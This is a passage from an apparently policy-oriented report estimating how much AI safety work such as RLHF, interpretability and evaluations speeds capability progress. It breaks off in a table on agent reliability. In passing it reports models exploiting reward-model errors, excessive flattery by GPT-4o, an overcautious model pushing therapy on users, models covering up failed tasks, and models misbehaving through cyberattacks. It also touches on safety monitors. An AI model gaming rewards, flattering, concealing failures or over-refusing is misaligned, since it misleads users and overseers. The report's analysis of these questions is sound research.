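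Measures of robustness, the ability to cope with unusual or hostile inputs, differ the most in how they correlate with capability. Image models' accuracy on ordinary pictures correlates at 0.98 with their accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that are hard to classify, but at −0.42 with their resistance to PGD, an attack that makes small, deliberate changes to an image. The PGD figure comes closer to an experiment than the others, because most of the models in that sample are versions of the same four networks, trained to resist attacks of different strengths. The negative correlation probably arises because this training reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures, which is evidence against a direct gain in capability but does not rule out indirect gains. Steiner points out that someone else could use work on robustness to help models handle new kinds of tasks, without adopting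 the rest of the safety plan it was meant for.

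## Training models on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produced the best-known capability spillover from safety research. Researchers concerned with AI safety made it work with large neural networks in 2017, and by late 2022 OpenAI was using it to train ChatGPT. People still disagree about how much it sped up AI development and how much of that speed-up would have happened anyway.

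### How the method works

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. This is simple when a program can calculate the reward, as in a video game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train systems for goals that nobody knew how to write as a formula, such as cleaning a table. They linked this difficulty to the worry that AI systems would pursue objectives that differ from what people want.

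The system learned its reward from people. A contractor watched two clips of a simulated robot or a game, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A neural network, now called a reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the system trained on the network's scores. People had to judge less than 1% of the system's behavior, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The trial-and-error algorithms already existed, and other researchers had been learning rewards from human ratings since at least 2009, in much simpler settings. The new work made the idea work at the scale of modern neural networks.

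InstructGPT is the clearest example of this method applied to language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built it at OpenAI from the language model GPT-3 and described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by contractors. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons, so the contractors could produce many comparisons with little work.

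A reward model learned from the comparisons. It gives each answer a score r, and the scores predict which of two answers people will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73%, and if A scores two points higher, it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible.

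In the last step the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is only an approximation of human judgment, however, and a language model can drift toward odd text that scores well and reads badly. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the original model:

total reward = r(answer) − β × log(p_new / p_old)

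Here p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to its answer, p_old is the probability it gave that answer before this step, and β sets how strongly drifting is penalized. The logarithm, averaged over many answers, is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two models are. OpenAI had already studied this tradeoff in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where a model that could drift further earned more reward but wrote less natural text.

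All three steps became useful for products. Comparisons let a company train for qualities that customers recognize but can't define, such as a reassuring tone. Reward models can also filter training data. The penalty lets a developer change how a model answers without erasing much of what it learned in pretraining. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a large industry that now sells RLHF training as a service.

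Safety researchers also did much of the engineering. Paul Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that OpenAI's safety team had to build the infrastructure for training on human feedback while colleagues were still developing GPT-2, and then refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Four of the 2017 paper's six authors later worked on commercial language models. Christiano and Jan Leike co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, and Dario Amodei and Tom Brown took part in a similar project at Anthropic.

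### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

InstructGPT's most famous result is that contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They did so even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the examples 71% of the time. In tasks such as summarizing a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

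The final stage of training took little computing. For the largest InstructGPT model, it used 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work), compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, more alignment work was a better investment than larger models.

Taken at face value, these numbers imply that 60 units of safety compute achieved more than 3,640 units spent on a larger model, which would put the spillover rate, χ, above 60. But a developer who wanted better answers could have got them with far fewer resources than a model a hundred times larger requires. The 71% figure uses the best prompt that two team members found for GPT-3 after searching for an hour each. InstructGPT also won about 73% of comparisons with a model that had only learned to imitate the contractors' answers. By the preference formula above, either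 method alone gave roughly 40 to 50% of the improvement over plain GPT-3.

The training also made InstructGPT do worse than GPT-3 on two reading comprehension tests, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, and translation from French. Such a loss is called an alignment tax. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the last stage of training removed most of the loss, though InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on translation and reading comprehension. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a low tax because a high one gives developers a reason to use the less aligned model.

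In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, to see whether RLHF reduces capabilities. They compared each model's scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and language before and after RLHF. The smaller models got worse. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, got better when answering without examples and stayed level when the prompt included some. However, nearly all the feedback was about answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models learned from judgments of text unlike their own.

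The tax was therefore zero or negative for large models, but spillover was not necessarily high. Where a few examples in the prompt had already brought out the model's ability, RLHF added nothing on average. RLHF modestly improved the largest model's score on a programming test, but giving the original model a good prompt worked slightly better.

The commercial benefit also came mainly from the helpfulness data. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and training for one worked against the other. Some early models were so cautious that they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The first round of data had about equal numbers of the two kinds of comparison, but later rounds added 74,000 for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmlessness. OpenAI had put helpfulness first in training InstructGPT, which usually followed instructions even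 when doing so could cause harm.

### Usable ability and new ability

Most of these gains seem to come from better access to abilities the model already had. OpenAI tested this for the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) by giving GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of many exams before and after RLHF. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Scores on individual exams changed much more, in both directions. For example, a chemistry olympiad score rose from 52% to 63%, and the SAT math score fell from 91% to 86%.

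Multiple-choice questions are a narrow test because a model only has to pick an answer. OpenAI did not make the same comparison for essays and other free responses, where the RLHF model's skill at following instructions would probably have given it an advantage. That skill is much of what customers pay for. GPT-3 could already summarize code or answer questions in French, but it needed careful prompting, and it answered one sample question about a program only about half the time.

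Bai and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether gains come from choosing among a model's existing behaviors or from learning new skills. For much of the training, reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, as expected from small changes to that model. They propose that the model might be choosing among existing behaviors while this relationship holds, and that new skills might appear as a departure from it. They call the question subtle and perhaps ill-defined.

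Lambert uses the term "elicitation theory" for the view that training after pretraining mostly draws out abilities a model already has. The gains from doing so can still be large. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI raised the average benchmark score of one small open model from 35 to 48 almost entirely by changing this later training. But Lambert thinks the theory holds only for lighter training and no longer describes frontier models, whose developers use far more compute for reinforcement learning.

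A floor's effect on capability progress also depends on how much of a model's ability people can use. If programmers have to coax a model for twenty minutes to get one working function, it barely speeds up their research, however much it knows. A safety method that removes the need for coaxing makes research faster and brings in revenue, even if the model's exam scores stay the same. But once a model reliably performs as well as it can, more work of this kind adds little until someone trains a stronger one.

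### What reasoning models took from RLHF

Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length before answering, and increasingly to act as agents. In much of this training, the reward comes from a program that checks whether a math answer is right or whether code passes its tests, rather than from human preferences. Lambert, whose group named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, writes that it builds extensively on the infrastructure and ideas of RLHF. He expects people to see RLHF as the step that led companies to invest in the newer approach.

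The clearest public record is of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, directly from a pretrained model, with rewards only for correct answers and the right format. The company left out learned reward models at this stage. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's report, quotes the company's explanation that during large-scale training, the language model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

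DeepSeek also developed the algorithm, GRPO. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report, credits Junxiao Song with proposing it and with introducing the automatic checks for math. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. It is a simpler variant of PPO, which OpenAI developed in 2017 for reinforcement learning in general and later used to train InstructGPT.

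*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, reports that the last stage of training returned to human preferences by adding reward models for helpfulness and safety, which became feasible only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. The final model was therefore trained with RLHF, but the jump in reasoning came before it. DeepSeek also found a small alignment tax when it rewarded the model for reasoning in one language, which readers prefer but which slightly lowered performance.

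Developers of reasoning models took from RLHF the practice of sampling answers from a large language model, scoring them and updating the model without ruining it, along with much of the software for doing so. The automatic checks, the stronger pretrained models and GRPO came from elsewhere. Reinforcement learning with a reward that a program can calculate is also older than RLHF, and capability researchers had good reason to try it on language models once those were good enough. RLHF may have helped them start sooner, but nobody has measured by how much.

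This connection matters a lot for the total spillover because reinforcement learning is now a major part of frontier training. R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining, and Lambert reports that the compute used for reinforcement learning has since grown dramatically. If RLHF brought this kind of training forward by even a few months, the effect could be larger than its effect on chatbots.

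The involvement of safety-minded researchers may have mattered more than the method of training on human feedback. Christiano thinks the main argument for harm is that these researchers helped train language models at all.

### Whether others would have done it anyway

In a 2023 post defending the decision to work on RLHF, Christiano argues that it had little effect on AI progress before 2023 because substitutes were readily available, its commercial effect was small, and other people would have developed it once it became important. He guesses that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on RLHF and early language models, sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

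The main substitute was imitation, which Christiano says worked nearly as well. The discussion focused on two OpenAI models from 2022. Text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate answers that human reviewers rated highly, while text-davinci-003 was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them, and a reader who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year agreed that the big improvement came earlier, with 002. But 002 was also built on a better pretrained model than the original GPT-3, so that improvement may not all have come from imitation. The comparison between 002 and 003 suggests that imitation could replace reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that human feedback was unnecessary, because 002 also relied on human ratings.

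Other evidence favors RLHF more. InstructGPT's 73% win rate was against pure imitation, and *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that models trained on ranked preferences did much better than imitation and often gained more from size. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and was Christiano's main critic in the discussion, pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was hostile to users in early 2023. An outsider had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that imitation could not yet produce a viable product. Another reader blamed poor training instead, since earlier models without RLHF did not share some of the chatbot's faults. Imitation may produce equally good answers on average but prevent fewer bad ones, which can determine whether a company is willing to release a product.

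Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about the commercial effect. Habryka credited ChatGPT with about $10 billion of extra AI investment, and RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was free and easy to use, and because people had not noticed how good language models had become. The disagreement narrowed when Habryka explained that the $10 billion was a share of $200 to 500 billion in total investment. Christiano could accept an increase of 2 to 5%, and estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at advanced AI and ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft.

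The hardest claim to check is that others would have developed RLHF in time. Christiano points to John Schulman, who already specialized in reinforcement learning and whose team built ChatGPT. Habryka objected that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and that the only other lab with its own RLHF program was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. Lambert's history supports Habryka on this point. Even after ChatGPT, many companies doubted they needed RLHF, and people often said that imitation was enough. But Google had trained its chatbot LaMDA on human ratings by early 2022, without reinforcement learning, so at least one large company was close to a substitute.

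*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a reply from 2023, rejects this defense entirely, arguing that bringing an advance forward is harmful even if someone else would have made it later. Few researchers worked at the frontier before ChatGPT, so an idea that seems obvious in hindsight might have waited for years. The reply's example is chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to write out its reasoning. A small circle of hobbyists knew about it for a few years before it spread and labs began to train models to do it. The reply also argues that progress compounds, so a small early push has a large effect later, and that small pushes add up when many researchers each excuse their own.

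Christiano agrees that doing things sooner matters, and had wanted RLHF early so he could start on harder safety problems. He disputes how much harm doing RLHF early caused. He also argues that holding it back would have made people underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would then have been faster and more abrupt once they found out, cancelling most of the benefit of the delay. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind, responded to the point about compounding by arguing that if capability grows exponentially, an advance that the rest of the field would need ten days to match brings every later milestone forward by only ten days.

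Shah's result holds for any model in which the pace of progress depends only on the current level of capability. In Gan's model, where total compute also doubles every six months, the effect shrinks with time. A year later, the field does about twice as much research per day, so a ten-day lead is worth only about five days. An advance can have a lasting effect if it changes something besides capability, such as how much investors spend or how many companies compete. Habryka's case against ChatGPT relies on such changes, which makes it stronger than the general argument about compounding.

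Better evidence could settle much of this. Internal records from Google and other companies with no ties to OpenAI's safety team would show whether those companies were working on preference training in 2021 and 2022, and how far they had got. A developer could also train two copies of the same model on equal budgets, one by imitation and one by RLHF, and offer them to similar customers. The difference in revenue and complaints would show how well imitation substitutes for RLHF. Records from the first teams to build reasoning models would show whether those teams started from RLHF software and staff or could have begun without either.

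### RLHF as a guide to research under a floor

How much of a floor's delay a discovery like RLHF would cancel depends on which estimate of RLHF's effect is right. In the earlier example, AI that outperforms top experts arrives 1.3 months (five to six weeks) later because the floor takes ten points of compute from capability research. If Habryka is right about ChatGPT and half of its effect was due to RLHF, RLHF brought advanced AI forward by four to eight weeks. One discovery of that size during the floor would cancel most or all of the delay. An advance that brought AI forward by four days, in line with Christiano's guess about his own work, would cancel about a tenth of it.

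People discuss RLHF because it succeeded, which makes it a poor sample of safety research. Christiano had expected more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, to start working with fairly small models, but they turned out to need models about a hundred times larger. An average over all the safety projects of those years would give a much lower χ than RLHF alone.

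RLHF also came early, when few people had tried to make language models follow instructions and easy gains remained. Every major developer now trains on human feedback, so a floor that funded more of this training would mostly support work that firms were going to do anyway. A new method for tasks that people cannot easily check might repeat the success of RLHF, and Christiano expects such work to make products more useful as well.

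A floor would weaken one of Christiano's arguments. He expects spillover to be a small part of total progress partly because safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up. A floor of 25% would make safety research a much larger part of the field, and companies choosing projects to satisfy a rule might be more interested in capability than safety researchers were in 2017.

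A floor would also supply compute, but RLHF needed little of it. The scarce inputs were the idea, a few years of work by a small team and the judgments of about 40 contractors. Ten times the compute would probably not have produced RLHF much sooner, so the return on the compute the team used is a poor guide to the return on additional compute.

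## Interpretability tools and evaluations

Unlike RLHF, which changes models directly, interpretability and evaluation research mostly produces knowledge, tools and test tasks. These make AI more capable only if someone uses them for that purpose, often months later and at another organization, so the spillover is harder to trace.

### What interpretability tools do

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations, which dozens of layers transform before the model predicts the next token. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as trying to explain how a model gets from input to output by analyzing these internal representations and mechanisms.

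Some tools find features, which are patterns in the activations that stand for something recognizable, such as legal language or a false statement. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the activations h as a much longer list a:

a = ReLU(W × h + b)

W and b are numbers learned in training, and ReLU turns every negative entry into zero. Training leaves only a few entries active for any given text, and people can often interpret these entries more easily than the original activations. A probe is a simpler tool, a classifier that predicts one chosen property from the activations.

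Researchers can also trace how a model reaches an answer by mapping which of its features influence which others. Anthropic's interpretability team reported on its website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Even for those prompts, the method captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Newer tools, such as the Jacobian lens, put activations into words. The lens estimates how small changes at a middle layer would affect what the model writes, averages these estimates over many positions in many texts, and uses the average to list the concepts present at that layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards the noisiest positions and more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

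Interpretability tools could also help engineers improve models. Someone who knows which computations matter for language could design an architecture that preserves them but uses less compute. Engineers could use a model's features to find training examples that exercise a weak skill. If a coding agent keeps abandoning long tasks, a readout of its middle layers might show that it wrongly treats the tests as broken, which would point to a fault in its training. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical uses of interpretability, groups these improvements into alignment, capability and efficiency.

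### From induction heads to H3 and Hyena

The best-documented spillover from interpretability began with a finding about attention, the part of a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) that lets each token draw on earlier ones. Attention consists of many units called heads. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads on the Transformer Circuits Thread. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mr Pereira" once, the head helps the model predict "Pereira" the next time "Mr" appears.

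Induction heads appear during training at about the same time as a sudden improvement in in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make these heads easier to form, the improvement shifted accordingly. They argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models, but called the case circumstantial.

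In attention, the model compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State-space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size and updating it at each token. They needed less computation for long texts but were worse at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) used two toy tasks to find out why. In the induction task, a marker appears among random letters, and when it appears again the model must give the letter that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3", then sees "a" and must answer "2".

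| Type of model | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 (the new design) | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer (attention) | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

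Fu and colleagues concluded that the older state-space models could not reliably store a token that followed a particular event, or compare tokens across a text. They built H3 to do both. One part of an H3 layer stores the last few tokens, a second holds information for the rest of the text, and multiplications between signals act as gates. To learn the pair "a 3", the first part detects that the previous token was "a", and a gate lets "3" into the long-term memory. When "a" comes up again, another gate lets "3" out. H3 closed 3.0 points of the 3.4-point perplexity gap between Gated State Spaces and a transformer.

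*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli et al., 2023) generalized the design. It used a wider set of toy tasks, which it describes as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", to identify which properties of attention a replacement needed. One is that the operation a layer performs should depend on its input. With 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity using 20% less training compute.

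In the earlier example, a floor cuts capability research from 50% to 40% of compute. If all the remaining research at the frontier needed 20% less compute for the same results, the slowdown would disappear. But Poli and colleagues measured this saving only in training, on a model hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3.

### How much of H3 came from interpretability

Interpretability research gave Fu and colleagues a reason to think the toy tasks mattered for real language, but it contributed less to the rest of their work. The associative recall test dates from a 2016 paper on memory in neural networks. H3's multiplications came from linear attention, an older approximation of attention that needs less computation. Much of H3's training speed came from FlashConv, an algorithm that uses chips more efficiently and is unrelated to induction heads.

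The results also limit how much of H3's performance can be credited to its new layer. The best version of H3 kept two ordinary attention layers and reached a perplexity of 19.6, one point better than the transformer. Gated State Spaces, which had failed the toy tasks, reached 19.8 when it also had two attention layers. The design inspired by induction heads therefore adds only 0.2 points once a model has some attention to do the recall.

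Even this limited contribution may not have reached the best models. In the discussion under *Interpretability externalities case study*, a LessWrong post about H3, one reader knew of several papers that credited interpretability for a capability advance, but none that had contributed to state-of-the-art models. The reader's explanation was that hand-designed structure rarely keeps its advantage as models grow, with a few exceptions such as attention. Work on state-space models did continue. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey that traces it to the later Mamba architecture, calls FlashConv, the part of H3 that owes least to interpretability, a direct ancestor of later algorithms fitted to the hardware.

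Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher, gives interpretability more credit. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he counts H3 among many clear cases in which interpretability improved models. His list also includes work on attention sinks, the tendency of many language models to attend to the first token regardless of its content. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) describes how Xiao and colleagues used this tendency to let models handle continuous streams of text by always keeping the first token in memory.

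Potts counts informal analysis as interpretability, including what engineers do while trying to improve a model. That definition is reasonable for the field but a poor guide to a floor's effects, because developers would do much of this work without one. Induction heads are a better example of what a floor might fund, because a safety-minded team studied them for their own sake. The resulting gain also went to academics elsewhere, so Anthropic would have missed it by measuring only its own spillover.

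### Choosing data and rewards from inside a model

Some recent methods use interpretability in training itself. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Insight to Action*, a project with Alibaba, used features to choose training data. They ran a model on sample math problems and picked out the features that were active on most of them. Next they amplified each feature in turn and kept those that most improved the model's answers. Every possible training example x then received a score:

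S(x) = sum of the activations of the chosen features on x

A high score means the example strongly activates features that help with math. Shi and colleagues trained models on the higher-scoring half of about 94,000 examples and compared them with models trained on the full set. Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model they tried, solved 37.8% of the test problems within eight attempts when trained on the higher-scoring half, compared with 32.2% when trained on the full set. Llama-3.1-8B solved 45.8% with the higher-scoring half and 45.0% with the full set.

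The advantage almost vanished for Qwen3-8B, the strongest of the three models, which scored 61.1% when trained on the selected half of the data and 60.8% when trained on all of it. On a test of 500 problems, that is a difference of one or two problems. The selected half still did better than a random half, which gave 58.7%, so the method may save some training compute. But Shi and colleagues first had to train an autoencoder for Qwen3, which uses up part of the saving.

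In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used probes to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. They wanted to reduce hallucinations, or false statements that a model presents as fact. A larger model with web search first checked claims in Gemma-3-12B's answers, and the researchers then trained probes to predict its verdicts from Gemma's activations. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma could keep, retract or correct it, and other probes scored the repair.

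The complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original model and did about as well on standard benchmarks. Only 10 of the 58 points came from the model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 13 came from repairing claims, and 35 came from placing the repairs in the text, where they also made the rest of the answer more accurate. Most of the benefit therefore requires running the monitor alongside the model.

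This research could have a larger spillover than better data selection because the probes were about 90 times cheaper per scored repair than the larger model with web search. Reasoning models learned mostly from tasks that a program can check, and developers want rewards for work that has no simple check. If probes could judge the quality of a research plan as cheaply as they judge a factual claim, a method developed to reduce false statements would become a general training method. Prasad and colleagues expect their approach to extend to other open-ended tasks, but they tested it on only one.

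Other results are further from practical use. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training texts lead small models to form induction heads and found that highly repetitive text, even apparent garbage, contributes disproportionately. A developer might add such text to make the heads form sooner. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes a simpler method from 2023. Researchers noticed that models attend more to relevant documents even when they fail to use them, and improved the answers by reordering the documents by attention.

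### The turn toward practical tools

Interpretability has also had few practical successes for safety. Potts could not name a clear one in 2025. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, people noticed from its behavior, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI fixed it without analyzing the model's internal mechanisms. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the field's founders, told Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead. Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from reverse-engineering models to solving specific safety problems and measuring its progress on them.

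Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim for a full understanding of models' mechanisms and now favors work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team changed its priorities partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less, and partly because models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating, including cyberattacks on real systems. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

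It is unclear whether this turn raises spillover. One reader of the H3 post argued that exploratory work helps capability most because it turns up all sorts of easy gains, few of which concern alignment. The reader recommended studying models' values instead, so that any use of the findings would probably be for safety. By that argument, a team that looks for hidden misconduct should produce fewer ideas like H3 than a team that studies how transformers work in general.

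Practical tools, however, are much closer to products. A method that finds out why a model covers up a failed task could also find out why it fails, which would be useful to engineers. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that teams now have to beat simpler methods that don't look inside the model, so work survives by improving a metric rather than by producing understanding. If customers care about the metric, as they do with hallucination rates, improving it is partly capability research.

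Spillover that arrives sooner also counts for more. The shift toward practical work will therefore probably increase the typical spillover from interpretability but make a large surprise about how models work less likely. Nobody has measured either effect.

### Whether to publish interpretability research

Concern about H3 was one reason for *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a post that collects opinions from the field. It proposes differential publishing, in which researchers show work with high capability potential to a few trusted people first and publish the rest widely. According to the post, interpretability had led to very few capability gains, but this may have been because the tools were too weak to help anyone. Better tools would be more useful for both safety and capabilities. The post also warns that a few publications will have most of the impact, so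 five harmless papers do not show that a major sixth would be harmless.

Nate Soares would prefer a large community that shares its findings internally, keeps them from outsiders and promises not to use them to advance capabilities. Another contributor, Lucius, thinks alignment may require understanding models well enough to write by hand one as good as GPT-2. Lucius expects such understanding could also make models far more capable, because people found today's architectures largely by guesswork.

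Nanda worries about direct contributions to capability, with induction heads as an example, but thinks trying to track indirect effects would paralyze the field. Nanda also thinks that what researchers choose to work on matters more than whether they publish it, and that secrecy would keep out the academics the field needs. Stephen Casper agrees that work too risky to publish is often better left undone. Casper also points out that many interpretability techniques make models perform worse, which would be a reason to publish them.

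Much of the disagreement is about how valuable one more capability idea is. In the comments on the H3 post, one reader argued that most interpretability findings will serve capability work because it is easier than alignment and more people do it. Another replied that capability work may be easier because there are already many ways to make progress, so one more adds little, while a single workable approach to a hard alignment problem could be worth a lot. If the reply is right, an interpretability finding speeds up capability only by the time researchers would have spent finding an alternative. The modest gap between H3 and Gated State Spaces, once both had attention layers, fits this view.

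A mandated minimum of safety research could take the decision whether to publish away from researchers, as the AI Futures Project's publication rule would. An exception for findings that might advance capabilities would amount to differential publishing, but it would also let a firm withhold the results that auditors and competitors would most want to see.

### How evaluations can feed training

An evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and scores the results. The score may gradually become a training target, even if no one copies the test. A developer first uses the score to choose between two versions of a model, then collects training data that resembles the tasks the model failed, and may finally train on tasks of the same kind.

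Reinforcement learning makes it easier to reuse evaluations for training. To train an agent on office work, a developer needs realistic tasks, a simulated computer to attempt them on and a program that checks the outcome. A good evaluation of agents already includes all three. Training on the exact tasks would make them useless as a test, because a high score would no longer show general ability, but the developer can keep the software and write new tasks.

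Evaluators also develop methods for drawing out a model's full ability. A model that fails a dangerous task with a careless prompt might succeed with a better one, so evaluators improve the instructions, provide tools, allow many attempts and sometimes train the model briefly on similar tasks. Suppose this raises success on a set of programming tasks from 20% to 45%. The company's product team can give customers the same instructions and tools, and its researchers can use them immediately. As with InstructGPT, the model may be no more capable, but it is more useful.

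The amount of spillover depends on what the test measures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gives models general suites of mostly software tasks and estimates the length of task they can complete, measured by how long it takes a human. The tasks test abilities close to those that companies sell and that are needed to automate AI research, so a training method or agent setup that raises the score is likely to advance capability directly.

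Tests of dangerous abilities vary more in their potential for spillover. Few customers want help with biological weapons, and a developer who trains against a test of that ability usually wants a lower score. The ability to find software flaws is also dangerous, but many companies would pay for it, and methods for drawing it out are useful to both defenders and attackers. Training for honesty probably adds little raw ability, although researchers would save time if an agent reliably reported that its experiment had failed. The correlations discussed earlier are not enough to determine how much spillover to expect.

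### Evidence of reuse

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, is a public example of a safety evaluation that became a general target. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after software developers had screened out faulty problems from an older benchmark. OpenAI was using the older benchmark in its safety framework to judge how autonomously models could act, and the faulty problems made models look less capable than they were. Other AI developers soon featured SWE-bench Verified scores in their launch announcements as a measure of coding skill. But they were already competing on coding benchmarks, so this does not show that the safety work sped up progress.

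Anthropic's descriptions of its own teams show how close testing and development can be. According to its *Alignment* page, one team builds "methods, environments, and datasets" for training Claude and also tests whether its models are honest and harmless. In *Societal Impacts*, the company's societal impacts team says it uses its findings for new evaluations, changes to Claude's behavior and product improvements. By Anthropic's own account, then, some safety-related research ends up in products, though the page gives no amounts.

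The link is weaker for tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes a team that tests the full extent of models' capabilities. It also lists a service that finds vulnerabilities in open-source software. The service could plausibly reuse methods from the tests, but that is an inference, as is the idea that developers turn safety environments into training environments on a large scale. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a list of projects that might advance both goals, includes evaluation because of open questions such as how to score work that has no single right answer. It argues that an overlap exists but does not measure it.

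The spillover from evaluations also depends on how a floor measures safety work. Building a test environment takes mostly skilled labor, while most of the compute goes to running models on the finished tasks. Suppose a team spends 10 units of compute building an environment and 90 running tests, and the environment saves capability researchers 8 units. The spillover rate is 0.08 if the runs produce nothing else of use. If a floor then requires 100 more units of the same tests, those units add no spillover. Spending the extra compute on AI agents that build new environments would add spillover, because capability researchers could use those environments too.

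### Evaluations that delay a release

Evaluations can also delay a model's release. If a test shows that a model helps with cyberattacks or deceives its users, the developer may hold it back. This can happen even when the evaluation's methods help the developer build the next model.

However, a delayed release slows deployment more than capability research. The developer can often keep using the model internally, and chips intended for customers may be free for experiments in the meantime. The delay slows research mainly by reducing revenue, which can mean buying chips later. In the example where all ten points come from capability research and χ is 0.2, having 5% fewer chips would raise the slowdown from 8.2% to 10.5%, almost what it would be without spillover. With compute doubling every six months, having 5% fewer chips means being about two weeks behind on purchases.

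So a fairly small but lasting delay in buying chips could cancel the spillover. But a developer with plenty of cash or outside investment might still buy its chips on schedule. Holding back the release would then protect the public without slowing research on the next model.

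## Reliability research, safeguards and automated researchers

Reliability research aims to make a model do what its users want every time, while safeguards stop people from misusing it. Customers pay for reliability, and safeguards can determine whether a developer sells a model at all. Reliability also affects how much research a developer will delegate to its own AI agents.

### Why small gains in reliability are worth so much

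Suppose an agent must complete 20 steps, any error ruins the task, and an error at one step doesn't make errors at other steps more likely. If p is the chance of getting a single step right, then

chance of completing the task = p²⁰

At 95% per step the agent completes about 36% of its tasks, and at 99% it completes about 82%.

| Success per step | 20-step tasks completed | 100-step tasks completed | Task length at which half succeed |
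|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
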